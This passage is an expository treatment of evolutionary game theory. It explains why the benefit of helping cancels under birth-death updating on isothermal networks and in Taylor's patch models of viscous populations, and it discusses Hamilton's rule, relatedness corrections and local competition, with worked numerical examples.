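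With a hundred players on each ring, bR > c would put the threshold for b/c at 1.06 in both. The true threshold is 2.04 under death-birth updating, and there is none under birth-death updating. The example correctly shows that relatedness between partners and the effects of help on fecundity are not enough together to predict the outcome, but not that the inclusive fitness effect gives a wrong answer. In their supplement, Nowak and colleagues get the same death-birth threshold by their own method and by inclusive fitness. They also acknowledge that some theorists now call the full sum "Hamilton's rule", and they direct this criticism at people who test or defend the simple version.

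Their wider objection is that inclusive fitness calculations need weak selection, effects that add up, and a restricted kind of population structure. The donation game on a fixed network under weak selection meets all three requirements, so the objection does not affect the birth-death result. The limits are real, however, and Taylor, Lillicrap and Cownden state the first two as assumptions of their theorem.

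David Queller had already suggested a way to keep the simple rule in 1994. Instead of comparing a recipient with the whole population, one compares it with the individuals who compete locally, its "economic neighbourhood". As Taylor and colleagues put the idea in their work on groups, altruism needs competition to extend over a larger area than help does. For birth-death updating one can make the comparison exact. Take the recipient's relatedness to the helper, subtract the average relatedness of those its offspring displace, and divide by the same difference for the helper itself. The result is −m divided by m(N − 1), or

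−1/(N − 1).

If R is replaced with relatedness measured against local competitors, the rule becomes −b/(N − 1) > c, which is the correct condition. On a ring of 100 individuals, a neighbour's relatedness is 0.94 measured against the whole population but −0.01 measured against local competitors.

Queller's correction makes the rule hold, but calculating the corrected figure requires knowing who displaces whom. Nowak and colleagues are therefore right that, in practice, a biologist with only genetic samples from the two rings could not tell them apart.

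Grafen, and Lehmann and colleagues, leave relatedness as it is and correct b and c. This still requires knowing who competes with whom. Taylor (2011), in *Group Theory in Homogeneous Populations*, names two situations in which the simple rule is safe: when b and c are complete changes in fitness and the act does not change anyone else's fitness, or when b and c are changes in fecundity and the resulting competition is spread at random over the whole population.

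Treating fecundity as fitness can change a prediction considerably. Taylor, Lillicrap and Cownden re-examine a model by Steven Frank in which members of a group compete for shared resources, and the more effort they put into competing, the less there is to share. Suppose a group has four members and three-quarters of offspring displace someone in their own group. Treating an individual's share of the resources as its fitness gives an equilibrium effort of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, because relatedness restrains the competition. If the share instead determines fecundity, and fitness is calculated from who displaces whom, the equilibrium effort is 0.75, however many offspring stay in the group.

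Relatedness can still matter for acts whose benefit to the actor is small. Lehmann and colleagues point out that whether an act is altruistic depends on whether its cost is counted in fecundity or in fitness. They make the point for populations in which all adults die at once, but it also applies on the ring of ten. Suppose an act raises the actor's fecundity by 1 and its neighbours' by 5 in total, so that b = 5 and c = −1. In terms of fecundity, the act is mutually beneficial. The score is 9 − 5 = 4, so selection favours it. Yet the actor's fitness changes by +1 − 2.5 = −1.5, because its neighbours are more likely to displace it, so the act is altruistic in terms of fitness. It spreads only because each neighbour gains 2 in fitness and is a close relative.

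The 2010 paper set off a long argument, much of it about insect societies. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, records that 137 researchers signed one of the critical replies. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, were still defending the paper's conclusions five years later. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, took them to mean that relatedness matters, but that other factors decide the outcome where it is high and constant, and replied that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule. For the two rings, it is obvious only if b and c are changes in fitness after competition. If b and c are changes in fecundity, then they and R are the same under birth-death and death-birth updating, so the simple rule cannot explain why the outcomes differ.

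## The proof for all regular graphs and its range

The argument from ancestry needed a network on which one can swap any two players, or at least one that looks the same from every site. Allen and colleagues do not need this symmetry because they average over the whole network. They assume only that contacts are mutual and that the weights of each player's contacts add up to the same total, which can be set to 1. Such a network is isothermal. On a regular graph each player has k contacts of weight 1/k, so all regular graphs are isothermal, including random ones in which no two sites have the same surroundings.

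An isothermal network can also be much less even than a regular graph. Everyone spends the same total time with others, but some players may divide it among many contacts while others spend it on one or two. (Some networks rule this out. In a star, the centre is the only contact of every outer player, so its total is far larger than theirs.)

### Doing better than one's neighbours

Births that add a cooperator and births that remove one happen across the same contacts with the same weights, so without selection they balance in every arrangement. With weak selection, the expected change in the number of cooperators in one step is δ/N times the sum, over all cooperators, of

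own payoff − average payoff of its neighbours.

Contacts between two cooperators cancel in this sum, because one gains from the comparison what the other loses. Only the payoff differences between cooperators and neighbouring defectors remain, as on the ring.

In the earlier example of a ring of ten, with five cooperators in a row, b = 5 and c = 1, the differences are:

| Cooperators | Own payoff | Average payoff of neighbours | Difference |
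|---|---|---|---|
| The middle one | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The two next to it | 4 | 2.75 | +1.25 each |
| The two at the ends | 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.75 each |

The sum is −1, although cooperators earn more than defectors on average. A cooperator has to earn more than the players it might replace, who might also replace it, and payoffs in the rest of the population don't matter here.

### From one step to a whole contest

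In some arrangements the sum is positive, so one has to add up the expected changes over a whole contest. A contest that starts with a lone cooperator ends with N cooperators with probability ρC and with none otherwise. The average is NρC, so the expected changes add up to NρC − 1. If the contest starts with a lone defector, they add up to 1 − NρD. Together the two totals equal N(ρC − ρD), so selection favours cooperation if it increases the expected number of cooperators over the two contests combined.

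Each of these changes contains the factor δ. Selection also alters which arrangements occur, but this adds to the total only terms in δ², which are negligible under weak selection. The calculation can therefore use the arrangements that neutral drift would produce, which depend only on who descends from whom.

### Coalescence times

The coalescence time of two players is the expected number of steps needed to trace them back to a common ancestor. Each step undoes the most recent birth in either line of descent and moves that line to the neighbouring site where the parent lived. On a ring of ten, players at distance d have a coalescence time of d(10 − d), which gives the numbers of births found earlier, such as 9 for neighbours and 16 for players two sites apart. When mutation is rare, the chance that two players differ in type is proportional to their coalescence time.

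Finding all the coalescence times on an arbitrary network requires solving an equation for every pair of sites. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) write in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that the largest population for which anyone has reported doing this is about 5,000. For birth-death updating on an isothermal network, two averages are enough, and both depend only on N.

The first average is the coalescence time for players one step apart, meaning a random player and one of its neighbours. Two lines start at the same site and run back in time, continuing independently whenever they meet. Because the total contact weight is the same at every site, each line visits all sites equally often in the long run. The lines therefore share a site in one step out of N, and the average wait between meetings is N steps. The first of those steps moves one line to a neighbouring site, so the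 average coalescence time for players one step apart is the remaining N − 1 steps.

The second average is for players two steps apart. Such a pair is picked by going from a random player to one of its neighbours and then to one of that neighbour's neighbours, which may be the first player. For two players one step apart, undoing the more recent of their births moves one line to a neighbouring site and leaves the lines two steps apart. This takes one of the N − 1 steps, so the average coalescence time for players two steps apart is N − 2.

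On the ring of ten, neighbours have a coalescence time of 9. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/2, where the coalescence time is 0, and otherwise ends two sites away, where it is 16, so the average is 8.

The derivation of N − 2 assumes that the graph has no self-loops, so no player is its own neighbour. With self-loops, some pairs one step apart would consist of a player and itself, and such a pair would have no birth to undo. In an unstructured population where everyone can be their own neighbour, the average for two steps is also N − 1, and the benefit has no effect. This agrees with the earlier finding that the −b in the score vanishes if players can be their own partners.

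Now return to the payoffs. A cooperator always pays c, while its neighbours pay c only if they cooperate. It is therefore behind them by c times the share of defectors among them, and over the two contests this share is proportional to N − 1. The cooperator receives b times the share of cooperators one step away, and its neighbours receive, on average, b times the share of cooperators two steps away from it. Its advantage in benefits is thus b times the difference between the share of defectors two steps away and the share one step away, which is proportional to (N − 2) − (N − 1), or −1. Together, cost and benefit give

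−c(N − 1) − b.

Defectors are slightly rarer two steps from a cooperator than one step from it because the two-step walk sometimes returns to the cooperator itself.

### Where symmetry fails but the average holds

One isothermal network that Allen and colleagues describe is a wheel, with a hub linked to every player on the rim. When the rim has four players, each link between the hub and a rim player has weight 1/4, and each link between neighbours on the rim has weight 3/8. The coalescence time for the hub and a rim player is 4.15.

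If the hub helps a rim player, that player's extra offspring displace players who are on average 3.11 births from the hub, 1.04 fewer than the recipient. If a rim player helps the hub, the hub's extra offspring displace players who are on average 3.19 births from the helper, 0.96 fewer than the recipient. On a symmetric network the difference would be exactly 1 in both cases. Here it is 1 only on average over the two cases, because either player may have been born more recently. Over the whole wheel, the average coalescence time is 4 for players one step apart and 3 for players two steps apart, as it must be when N = 5.

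The proof requires mutual contacts, so it doesn't cover the ring of five on which offspring went clockwise four times as often as anticlockwise. Selection could favour helping on that ring.

### The Isothermal Theorem

Isothermal networks were already known in evolutionary theory from a theorem that Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak published in 2005. It concerns a mutant whose fecundity is always r times that of everyone else, whoever its neighbours are. Under birth-death updating, such a mutant has the same fixation probability on every isothermal network as in an unstructured population of the same size. For example, if r = 0.9 and N = 10, the mutant takes over with probability 5.9 per cent on a ring, a complete graph or any other isothermal network.

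Offspring can cross any contact between a mutant and a non-mutant in either direction with the same weight, so the number of mutants is r times as likely to rise as to fall, however the mutants are arranged. The network affects only how often that number changes.

A cooperator with b = 0 is a mutant of this kind, since it loses c wherever it is. The theorem then gives the cost term of the score, −c(N − 1). When b is positive, a cooperator's fecundity depends on its neighbours, so the odds that the number of cooperators rises or falls depend on their arrangement. Allen and colleagues show that the comparison between ρC and ρD is still the same on every isothermal network. Their result holds only for weak selection, while the Isothermal Theorem holds for any r.

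### Other benefits and other games

The proof also extends to benefits that travel beyond immediate neighbours. Allen and colleagues consider microbes that release a useful substance, such as a molecule that captures iron, which then spreads through the network. Let φ be the average share of the total benefit b that returns to the producer. Under birth-death updating, selection favours production if

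−c(N − 1) + b(Nφ − 1) > 0.

The condition does not depend on how the rest of the benefit is spread among the other players. With N = 100 and c = 1, a producer that keeps a tenth of the benefit needs b > 11. In a large population the condition becomes bφ > c, so the benefit a producer keeps must exceed the cost of producing it.

Many games don't consist of a fixed cost and a fixed benefit. For a general game between types A and B, let a be A's payoff against A, b its payoff against B, c the payoff of B against A, and d the payoff of B against B. (In this and the next three paragraphs, the four letters stand for these matrix entries and not for costs and benefits.) Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, showed that for a wide class of populations, weak selection favours A over B if

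σa + b > c + σd.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population and the update rule but not on the game. It gives the weight of encounters within a type relative to encounters between types. In a large unstructured population, σ is close to 1, and the condition is that A does better than B against an opponent who is equally likely to be either type.

The proof by Tarnita and colleagues requires either birth or death to be independent of payoff. Under birth-death updating, payoff affects both, because players with successful neighbours die more often. They state that the condition holds for this rule too but leave the proof to another paper. Allen and colleagues find that on every isothermal network

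σ = (N − 2)/N,

the value given earlier for a ring and for an unstructured population. For the donation game the condition then reduces to the familiar score.

Because σ is below 1, birth-death updating also does not help types that do well only among their own kind. Suppose a = 5, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2. Players in an all-A population earn more than players in an all-B population, but an A player earns nothing against a B player. Selection favours A only if 5σ > 4 + 2σ, so σ must exceed 4/3. No isothermal network reaches this value under birth-death updating.

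### Starting from any arrangement

The results so far concern a single mutant at a random site. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, developed a method that treats weak selection as a small disturbance of neutral drift and adds up the expected changes that result. Chen applied it to all regular graphs, with any number of cooperators at random sites. The results are exact to first order in δ. They cover death-birth updating and imitation updating, a similar rule under which a player may also keep its own type, but not birth-death updating.

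Chen and colleagues used the method for birth-death updating in 2016. For the donation game on any regular graph, they found the probability that n cooperators take over from any given arrangement. With b and c again standing for benefit and cost, and with averaged payoffs, it is

n/N − (δ/2) × [c × n(N − n)/N + b × s],

where s is the number of contacts between cooperators and defectors, divided by Nk. This result too is exact to first order in δ. Both terms in the bracket are positive whenever both types are present, so no arrangement gives n cooperators a better chance than the neutral n/N. A lone cooperator always has k contacts with defectors, which makes s equal to 1/N at every site. To this order, then, its chances don't depend on where it starts.

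The arrangement of cooperators has very little effect. Suppose half the players on a wrapped ten-by-ten lattice cooperate, with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.001. If the cooperators fill five adjacent columns, they have 20 contacts with defectors, and cooperation takes over with probability 48.74 per cent. If they are placed in a chequerboard pattern, all 200 contacts on the lattice are between cooperators and defectors, and the probability is 48.63 per cent. If only the cost counted, the probability would be 48.75 per cent.

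Chen and colleagues also calculate σ for any starting arrangement, by comparing that arrangement with the one in which every player has switched type. The value is always below 1. It is again (N − 2)/N for a single mutant, 0.996 for the five columns and 0.961 for the chequerboard.

### The replicator equation on graphs

One can also ask how the share of each type changes over time. In an infinite unstructured population the replicator equation describes this: a type's share grows in proportion to the difference between its average payoff and the population's. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived a version for regular graphs with more than two neighbours per player. It is the ordinary equation with a changed payoff table. Under birth-death updating, the payoff of type i against type j increases by

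(i against i + i against j − j against i − j against j)/(k − 2),

where "i against j" is the payoff that i earns from j in the original game. The payoff of j against i falls by the same amount.

For a cooperator against a defector, the four payoffs are b − c, −c, b and 0, so the change is −2c/(k − 2). The b that cooperators give one another cancels the b that a cooperator gives a defector, leaving only the cost. Cooperators then decline as they do in an unstructured population, but more slowly. With k = 4 and payoffs averaged over neighbours, they decline two-thirds as fast, because clustering leaves fewer places where one type can replace the other. Ohtsuki and Nowak obtained the same equation for pairwise comparison, in which a random player compares its payoff with one neighbour's and is more likely to copy a neighbour that earned more.

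This equation is approximate because it relies on pair approximation, whereas the results of Allen and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are exact. It still agrees with their results for the donation game in a large population.

The equation also shows that the network can matter in other games. Suppose cooperators earn 3 from each other and 2 from a defector, while defectors earn 4 from a cooperator and nothing from each other. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the two coexist. In an infinite unstructured population, two-thirds of the players cooperate. On a regular graph with k = 4, a cooperator's payoff against a defector rises to 2.5 and a defector's payoff against a cooperator falls to 3.5, so the share of cooperators settles at five-sixths.

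This doesn't contradict the result about σ. That result shows only which of two types selection favours, not how large that type's majority will be. In this game, selection favours cooperators with or without the network, provided the population has more than six players.

### When a straight front favours cooperators

On the ring, the expected number of cooperators falls in the next step from any mixed arrangement, but on a square lattice it can rise. In the same five adjacent columns of cooperators, a cooperator at the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b/4 − c, while the defector facing it has one and earns b/4. The cooperator earns b/2 − c more than the defector, so the expected number of cooperators rises in the next step if b > 2c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are 2.75 and 1.25.

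A calculation by Chen and colleagues explains why this advantage doesn't last. As above, the benefit helps cooperators whenever defectors are more common two steps from a cooperator than one step from it. Under neutral drift, each birth fills a site with a copy of a neighbour, so players in contact come to resemble players who were two steps apart. The number of mixed contacts therefore tends to rise if pairs two steps apart are more often mixed than pairs of neighbours, and to fall if they are less often mixed.

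The benefit therefore helps cooperators while the border between the types is getting longer and hurts them while it is getting shorter, in exact proportion to the change. A straight front is about the shortest possible border, and random births lengthen it by making it ragged. The first cooperator to cross it turns one mixed contact into three. But this cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns b/4 − c, or 0.25, while the defectors on either side of it now have two each and earn 2.5.

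Every contest ends with a single type and no border, so any length the border gains along the way must disappear, together with its original length. The benefit's total effect on the probability of takeover is therefore −δb/2 times s, the measure of the original border in the formula above. For the five columns, this lowers the probability by about 0.01 percentage points, despite the good start.

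This also explains why the benefit cancels on the ring, where a single block of cooperators has exactly two mixed contacts, whatever its length, until one type disappears.

### Stronger selection

All this assumes that neutral drift shapes the border and that selection changes the outcome only slightly. How weak selection must be for this to hold depends on the network. Chen and colleagues note that the method gives a definite range of δ in which the first-order term gives the right answer, and that this range depends on how quickly the population comes to consist of one type. Contests take longer in large populations, so small effects have more time to build up, and a δ that is small enough for a hundred players may be too large for ten thousand. Jeong and colleagues found that, for some games, even the condition for selection to favour a type depends on the order in which one lets δ shrink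 and N grow.

Wang and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice of 10,000 players under death-birth updating and found that the behaviour can change abruptly as selection gets stronger. With a selection strength of 0.01, the population looked much as it would under neutral drift and soon consisted of one type. With a strength of 0.1, both types persisted in a fluctuating mixture. Fixation probabilities under weak selection are of little use for describing such a population. The birth-death proofs concern a different update rule, but they also assume near-neutral drift.

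On a ring and on a complete graph, ρC is smaller than ρD at any strength of selection, as long as fecundity rises with payoff, because a cooperator there always earns less than the defectors it could replace. Population structure can still affect how long a contest takes. In an unstructured population, strong selection can make two types coexist for a very long time if each does better when rare. Altrock and colleagues proved that on a ring some games of this kind end much sooner, after a time that grows only as a power of N.

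No such argument works on a square lattice, because a cooperator can earn more than the defector facing it. If fecundity is e raised to the power δf, with δ = 1, b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator at a straight front is about 4.5 times as likely to replace the defector opposite as to be replaced by it. Selection this strong may advance the front well before drift makes it ragged.

But an uneven advance will eventually leave a defector with cooperators on three sides. That defector earns 3.75, while a cooperator next to any defector can earn at most 2.75, so the defector is likely to spread back into the cooperators' territory. The outcome depends on how often selection produces each of these shapes. According to Wang and colleagues, exact analysis at such strengths is feasible only on special structures such as stars, so lattices require simulation.

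## The same result in populations with limited dispersal

Fourteen years before the work on graphs, biologists found that the benefit of helping others also cancels out in models of animals and plants that stay near their birthplace. They were asking the broader question of whether such organisms should evolve to help their neighbours. Their models look different from the donation game on a graph, because several females may share a site, the population may be infinite, and all parents usually die at the same time.

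### Hamilton's expectation

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, called populations "viscous" if their members cannot or do not move far from where they were born. Every individual in such a population lives among its relatives, so Hamilton expected traits for giving to be most common and most highly developed in the most viscous species, and unrestrained competition to be typical of species that mix freely. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, point out that the idea is attractive because it could explain altruism even in organisms that are unlikely to recognise their kin, since their neighbours will probably be kin.

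Hamilton called the prediction rough because the mathematics behind it assumed random mating, which is unlikely in a viscous population. Local competition was a bigger problem, and Hamilton came close to it in the same paper, which considers a population divided into batches of fixed size, each with a fixed amount of resources to turn into offspring. J. B. S. Haldane had given the examples of embryos in one womb and seeds that germinate close together. An individual with 10 per cent more fecundity than its only rival takes 1.1/2.1 of their resources, or 52.4 per cent, which is only about 5 per cent more than an equal share. Hamilton found that competition in pairs halves the speed of selection, and that the slowing disappears in very large batches. He did not ask how this kind of competition would affect helping in a viscous population.

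By 1971 Hamilton was more pessimistic. Taylor's *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* quotes his view that a population without long-range migration, and without room for its thriving areas to expand, is "rather hostile to altruism". Taylor also credits Grafen with observing, in the early 1980s, that selection favours helping only to the extent that a group can export some of its extra offspring to places where they compete with less closely related individuals. Nobody had yet worked out the relative sizes of the two effects of viscosity.

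### A simulation on a grid

In 1992 David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin compared them in a computer simulation. Taylor's (1992) *Altruism in viscous populations* describes the set-up. Breeding females occupy a grid and interact with their neighbours, and their offspring disperse only locally, if at all. A helper loses some fitness by helping but receives some of the benefit herself.

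Many earlier models included a stage at which the whole population mixed, so helpers could spend part of their lives among relatives and then send their offspring out to compete with strangers. The simulation had no such stage. Neighbours became closely related, as Hamilton had expected, but clusters of helpers could not send their extra offspring to distant parts of the grid, and neighbouring non-helpers easily invaded the clusters. Whatever the dispersal rate, selection favoured helping only if the helper's own share of the benefit was larger than her cost, just as in a well-mixed population.

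Taylor proved that relatedness and competition balance exactly in a population with a simpler layout. A simulation could provide evidence of an exact balance but couldn't prove it.

### Taylor's patch model

The population consists of infinitely many patches, each with N breeding females. (In earlier sections, N was the size of the whole population.) In the simplest version, reproduction is asexual, so a daughter is a genetic copy of her mother. Each generation goes through four steps.

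1. Every helper loses c in fecundity and provides a total benefit b, which all N females on the patch share equally. The helper is one of them, so she gets b/N back.
2. Every female has a large number of offspring and then dies.
3. Each offspring stays on the patch with probability s. Otherwise it leaves for a distant patch, where it has no relatives.
4. On every patch, the offspring that stayed and those that arrived compete for the N breeding places.

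As on graphs, selection is weak, and the question is whether the inclusive fitness effect of helping is positive. Let R be a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. Taylor's account of one act of helping has three entries:

| What changes | Number of offspring | Relatedness to the helper |
|---|---|---|
| The helper has fewer offspring of her own | −c | 1 |
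| The females on the patch have more offspring | b | R |
| Other offspring on the patch lose their places | −s(b − c) | sR |

The third entry needs some explanation. Helping adds b − c offspring to the patch, and a share s of them stay. The number of breeding places is fixed, so each one that stays takes the place of another competitor. That competitor was born on the patch with probability s, in which case its average relatedness to the helper is R, and otherwise it is an unrelated immigrant. Its average relatedness is therefore sR. The extra offspring that leave also displace others, but only strangers, who count for nothing. Multiplying and adding gives

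−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

To go further one needs R, which itself depends on dispersal. Take two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/N they have the same mother, and their relatedness is 1. If they have different mothers, they are related only if both mothers were born on the patch, which has probability s². The mothers were then themselves two offspring born on the same patch, so their relatedness is R. This gives

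R = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N] × s²R,

and therefore R = 1/[N − (N − 1)s²]. The same equation can also be written as R − s²R = (1 − s²R)/N. Putting this into the sum turns it into

(1 − s²R) × (b/N − c).

The first factor is always positive, so selection favours helping if

b/N > c.

The condition does not depend on dispersal. With four females on a patch, b must be more than four times c, whether nearly all offspring stay or nearly all leave. The table uses values exactly at this threshold, b = 4 and c = 1.

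| | All leave (s = 0) | Half stay (s = 0.5) | Nine-tenths stay (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Helper's lost offspring | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Extra offspring on the patch | +1 | +1.23 | +2.55 |
| Displaced offspring | 0 | −0.23 | −1.55 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As more offspring stay at home, the extra offspring on the patch are more closely related to the helper, and their contribution rises from 1 to 2.55. The loss from displacement rises by the same amount.

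Dispersal still affects the strength of selection, through the factor 1 − s²R. When helping is harmful, limited dispersal slows its loss but does not reverse it. If b is 3 instead of 4, for example, helping is harmful at every s, but the sum is −0.23 when half the offspring stay and −0.12 when nine-tenths do.

### What happens to the help given to others

The condition b/N > c includes only the helper's own share of the benefit. The rest goes to the other females on the patch, who are close relatives of the helper when s = 0.9.

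The helper is related to another female on the patch only if both were born there, so their relatedness is s²R, or 0.52 in this example. Suppose the help gives that female one extra offspring. This offspring stays on the patch with probability 0.9, the offspring it displaces was born there with probability 0.9, and the relatedness of such an offspring to the helper is 0.64. The product of these numbers is also 0.52, so the helper's expected loss of relatives through competition cancels her gain through her neighbour.

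This happens because both relatedness and competition depend on two individuals staying where they were born. The helper and her neighbour are related only if neither has dispersed. The neighbour's extra offspring displaces a relative of the helper only if both the offspring and that relative stay at home.

If helpers gave the whole benefit to the other females, b would therefore drop out and only the cost would remain. This matches the score on a very large regular graph, where the −b term is negligible.

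Queller's correction to Hamilton's rule, published in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), measures relatedness against the offspring that local competition displaces. On this measure, relatedness to another female on the patch is exactly 0 at any s. The average over the whole patch, including the helper, is (R − s²R)/(1 − s²R) = 1/N, so Hamilton's rule becomes b/N > c.

Selection can, however, favour helping others at another point in the life cycle. Taylor supposes that each female has k offspring, which help one another just before they disperse. The three terms in the calculation stay the same, and so does the condition b/N > c, but kN individuals now share the benefit. With N = 4, k = 10, b = 5 and c = 1, an offspring that helps loses 1 and gets back 0.125, yet selection favours the behaviour.

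The reason is that these offspring have not been through dispersal yet. Their average relatedness within the group is R, which is 0.64 if nine-tenths of them will stay, while each extra offspring displaces others whose average relatedness is 0.52. By the time the survivors are breeding adults, immigrants have replaced some of them, and relatedness between neighbours has fallen to 0.52. Taylor concluded that the timing of help matters more than the overall amount of mixing, and that altruism should evolve most easily just before individuals disperse.

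The cancellation doesn't depend on asexual reproduction either. In the sexual version of the model, offspring mate on the patch where they were born, the males die, and the mated females then stay or leave. A mother's relatedness to her own offspring is now r, which is less than 1. This r replaces 1 in both the account and the equation for R, so the condition is again b/N > c. Taylor obtained the same condition for haplodiploid species, such as ants, bees and wasps, in which males develop from unfertilised eggs.

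### Any pattern of dispersal

In the patch model, offspring either stay at home or go so far away that they meet no relatives. Real seeds also land at distances in between. Taylor's other 1992 paper, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, therefore models a population with a single annual plant at every point of an infinite lattice in one, two or three dimensions. Every plant scatters its seeds in the same pattern. At the end of the season all the plants die, and the seeds that have landed at a site compete for it.

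Taylor distinguishes two ways in which plants can be close. Genetic closeness is relatedness, and competitive closeness is how often one plant's seeds take sites that the other's seeds would have won. Short dispersal increases both, and Taylor proves that they balance exactly. A plant's effects on the fecundity of other plants therefore make no difference to its inclusive fitness, however closely related the plants are, and only its effect on its own fecundity matters. Neighbouring plants should compete for resources as fiercely as if they were unrelated.

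How closely a helper and a recipient are related depends on where their parents grew, and each parent's site is one seed flight from its offspring's. The recipient's extra seed flies to a new site and displaces another seed there, so the plant that loses is the displaced seed's parent, which is one flight from that site. Two flights are therefore involved in each case. Because seeds disperse in the same pattern everywhere, the distance and direction from the helper to the losing parent vary in the same way as those from the helper's parent to the recipient's parent. The helper is therefore as closely related, on average, to the losing parent as to the recipient.

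In a small example, five players occupy a ring. All of them die in every generation, and each newborn competes for one of the two sites next to its parent's, chosen with equal probability. One can measure relatedness as on the ring of ten, by counting the births that separate two players from their common ancestor.

| Distance from the helper | Births separating the player from the helper | Average for the parents whose offspring lose places |
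|---|---|---|
| 0 (the helper) | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 |

Under birth-death updating, the average for the displaced players was always one birth lower than the recipient's own figure. Here it is two births lower, because each generation adds a birth to both lines of descent. The helper's own figure rises by 8, which is twice the number of other players. All the terms have doubled, so for a ring of N players the inclusive fitness effect has the same sign as before, that of

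−c(N − 1) − b.

The proof in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* covers both birth-death updating and populations in which all adults die together, for networks that look the same from every site and have symmetric dispersal. Its main idea is that an extra offspring causes losses to a circle of players around the recipient. Under birth-death updating, a newborn replaces a living adult one dispersal step from its parent. If all the adults die together, a newborn competes with other newborns, whose parents may live two steps from its own. Relatedness builds up one step at a time in the first case and two steps at a time in the second, so competition and relatedness match in both. They no longer match if some adults survive into the next generation while newborns compete for the sites of those that died.

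The relatedness itself can be very different. On the five-player ring, the helper is more closely related to the players two places away than to its immediate neighbours, because two players with one site between them can be offspring of the same parent. This effect would be extreme on a wrapped lattice with an even number of sites along each side. If the sites were coloured like a chessboard, the offspring of players on black squares would always land on white squares and vice versa, so the lattice would hold two separate populations. *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* avoids this by giving each player a 1 in 121 chance of being replaced by its own offspring. On a lattice of 576 sites with four neighbours each, relatedness between neighbours is then 0.55 if players die one at a time, and 0.06 if they all die at once. After correction for local competition,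 it is −0.002 in both cases.

The two life cycles differ if offspring drift in one direction. In the earlier ring of five, where offspring went clockwise four times as often as anticlockwise, birth-death updating favoured helping the clockwise neighbour if b was more than five times c. This advantage disappears if all the players die at once. The recipient's extra offspring drifts clockwise, but so did the offspring it displaces, so the two drifts cancel when we trace the displaced offspring back to its parent. A neighbour on either side is now 37.5 births from the helper, and the parents whose offspring lose places are on average 35.5 births away, which is two fewer, as before. Taylor's result for annual plants therefore holds even with steady winds or currents, which can change the outcome under birth-death updating.

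Taylor explains why helpers cannot escape the problem by sending their offspring further away. Longer dispersal makes a recipient's offspring less likely to compete with the helper's, but it also makes the recipient less closely related to the helper, and the two changes cancel. Elastic expansion, Hamilton's term for when an area with many helpers can support more individuals, would make a difference. It cannot happen in Taylor's result because every site holds exactly one plant.

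*Kin selection of time travel* adapts the patch model to organisms whose offspring may lie dormant before they compete for a place. Dormancy spreads relatives over time, as dispersal spreads them over space. If the chance of becoming dormant doesn't depend on how crowded the patch is, the rate of dormancy doesn't affect whether selection favours altruism.

### When a few mothers produce most of the offspring

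Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, object that the balance in the patch model is exact only in a special case. The derivation uses N both as the number of females who share the benefit and to set the probability, 1/N, that two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother.

The second use assumes that, apart from the effects of helping, all the females on a patch have about the same number of offspring. If a few of them have most of the offspring for reasons other than helping, such as a better nest site, two offspring are more likely to be siblings. Population geneticists describe this with an effective size, Ne, which is the number of equally productive females that would give the same relatedness. Whitlock and Van Dyken say Ne is commonly smaller in nature than the actual number of females.

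For example, four females could share the benefit while relatedness builds up as if there were only two, with the rest of Taylor's account unchanged. The threshold for b/c is still 4 if all the offspring leave, but it falls to 3.4 if half of them stay and to 2.7 if nine-tenths do. With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9, selection favours helping even though a helper gets back only 0.75 of the 1 she gives up. Limited dispersal now favours helping, as Hamilton first expected, but less strongly than the simple rule bR > c predicts. At s = 0.9, relatedness to an average member of the patch is 0.76, so that rule would put the threshold at 1.3 instead of 2.7.

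The objection is correct for patches, and it means that exact cancellation should be rare in natural populations of this kind. Most of the effect of competition remains, however, and Whitlock and Van Dyken themselves describe local competition as important. The objection does not apply to birth-death updating on a regular graph, because the same probabilities of whose offspring replaces whom determine both how closely neighbours are related and whom an extra offspring displaces. The proofs therefore do not need a second population size.

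### Altruism before and after competition

One can also accept the condition b/N > c but object to how it is interpreted. Taylor reads it as the condition for a net benefit to the helper, so that the behaviour that spreads among breeding females is not altruism. The helper does gain a net benefit in fecundity, but Hamilton defined altruism by the number of surviving offspring, and by that measure the behaviour can still be altruistic, as it was on the ring of ten.

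In a patch of four females with s = 0.9, b = 8 and c = 1, each female receives 2, so the helper's fecundity rises by 1 and that of each of the other three by 2. The patch therefore has 7 extra offspring. Of these, 6.3 stay at home, where they displace some immigrants and 5.67 offspring born on the patch. The four females share the loss of the 5.67 equally, losing about 1.42 each.

| | Change in fecundity | Change after competition |
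|---|---|---|
| The helper | +1 | −0.42 |
| Each of the other three females | +2 | +0.58 |

After competition, the helper has fewer surviving offspring than if she had not helped, and the other three have more. She is an altruist in Hamilton's sense, and selection favours her behaviour because the females who gain are relatives. With these values of N and s, this holds whenever b is between 4 and about 17 times c. If only half the offspring stay, the range narrows to between 4 and 5 times c.

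*Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* nevertheless recommends defining altruism by the effects before competition. Measuring the final effects in the field would mean following many individuals over a long period, which probably nobody has done. The same paper shows that, if the help goes entirely to another individual, an act that lowers the actor's fecundity and raises the recipient's also lowers the actor's final number of offspring, so the act is not selfish under either definition.

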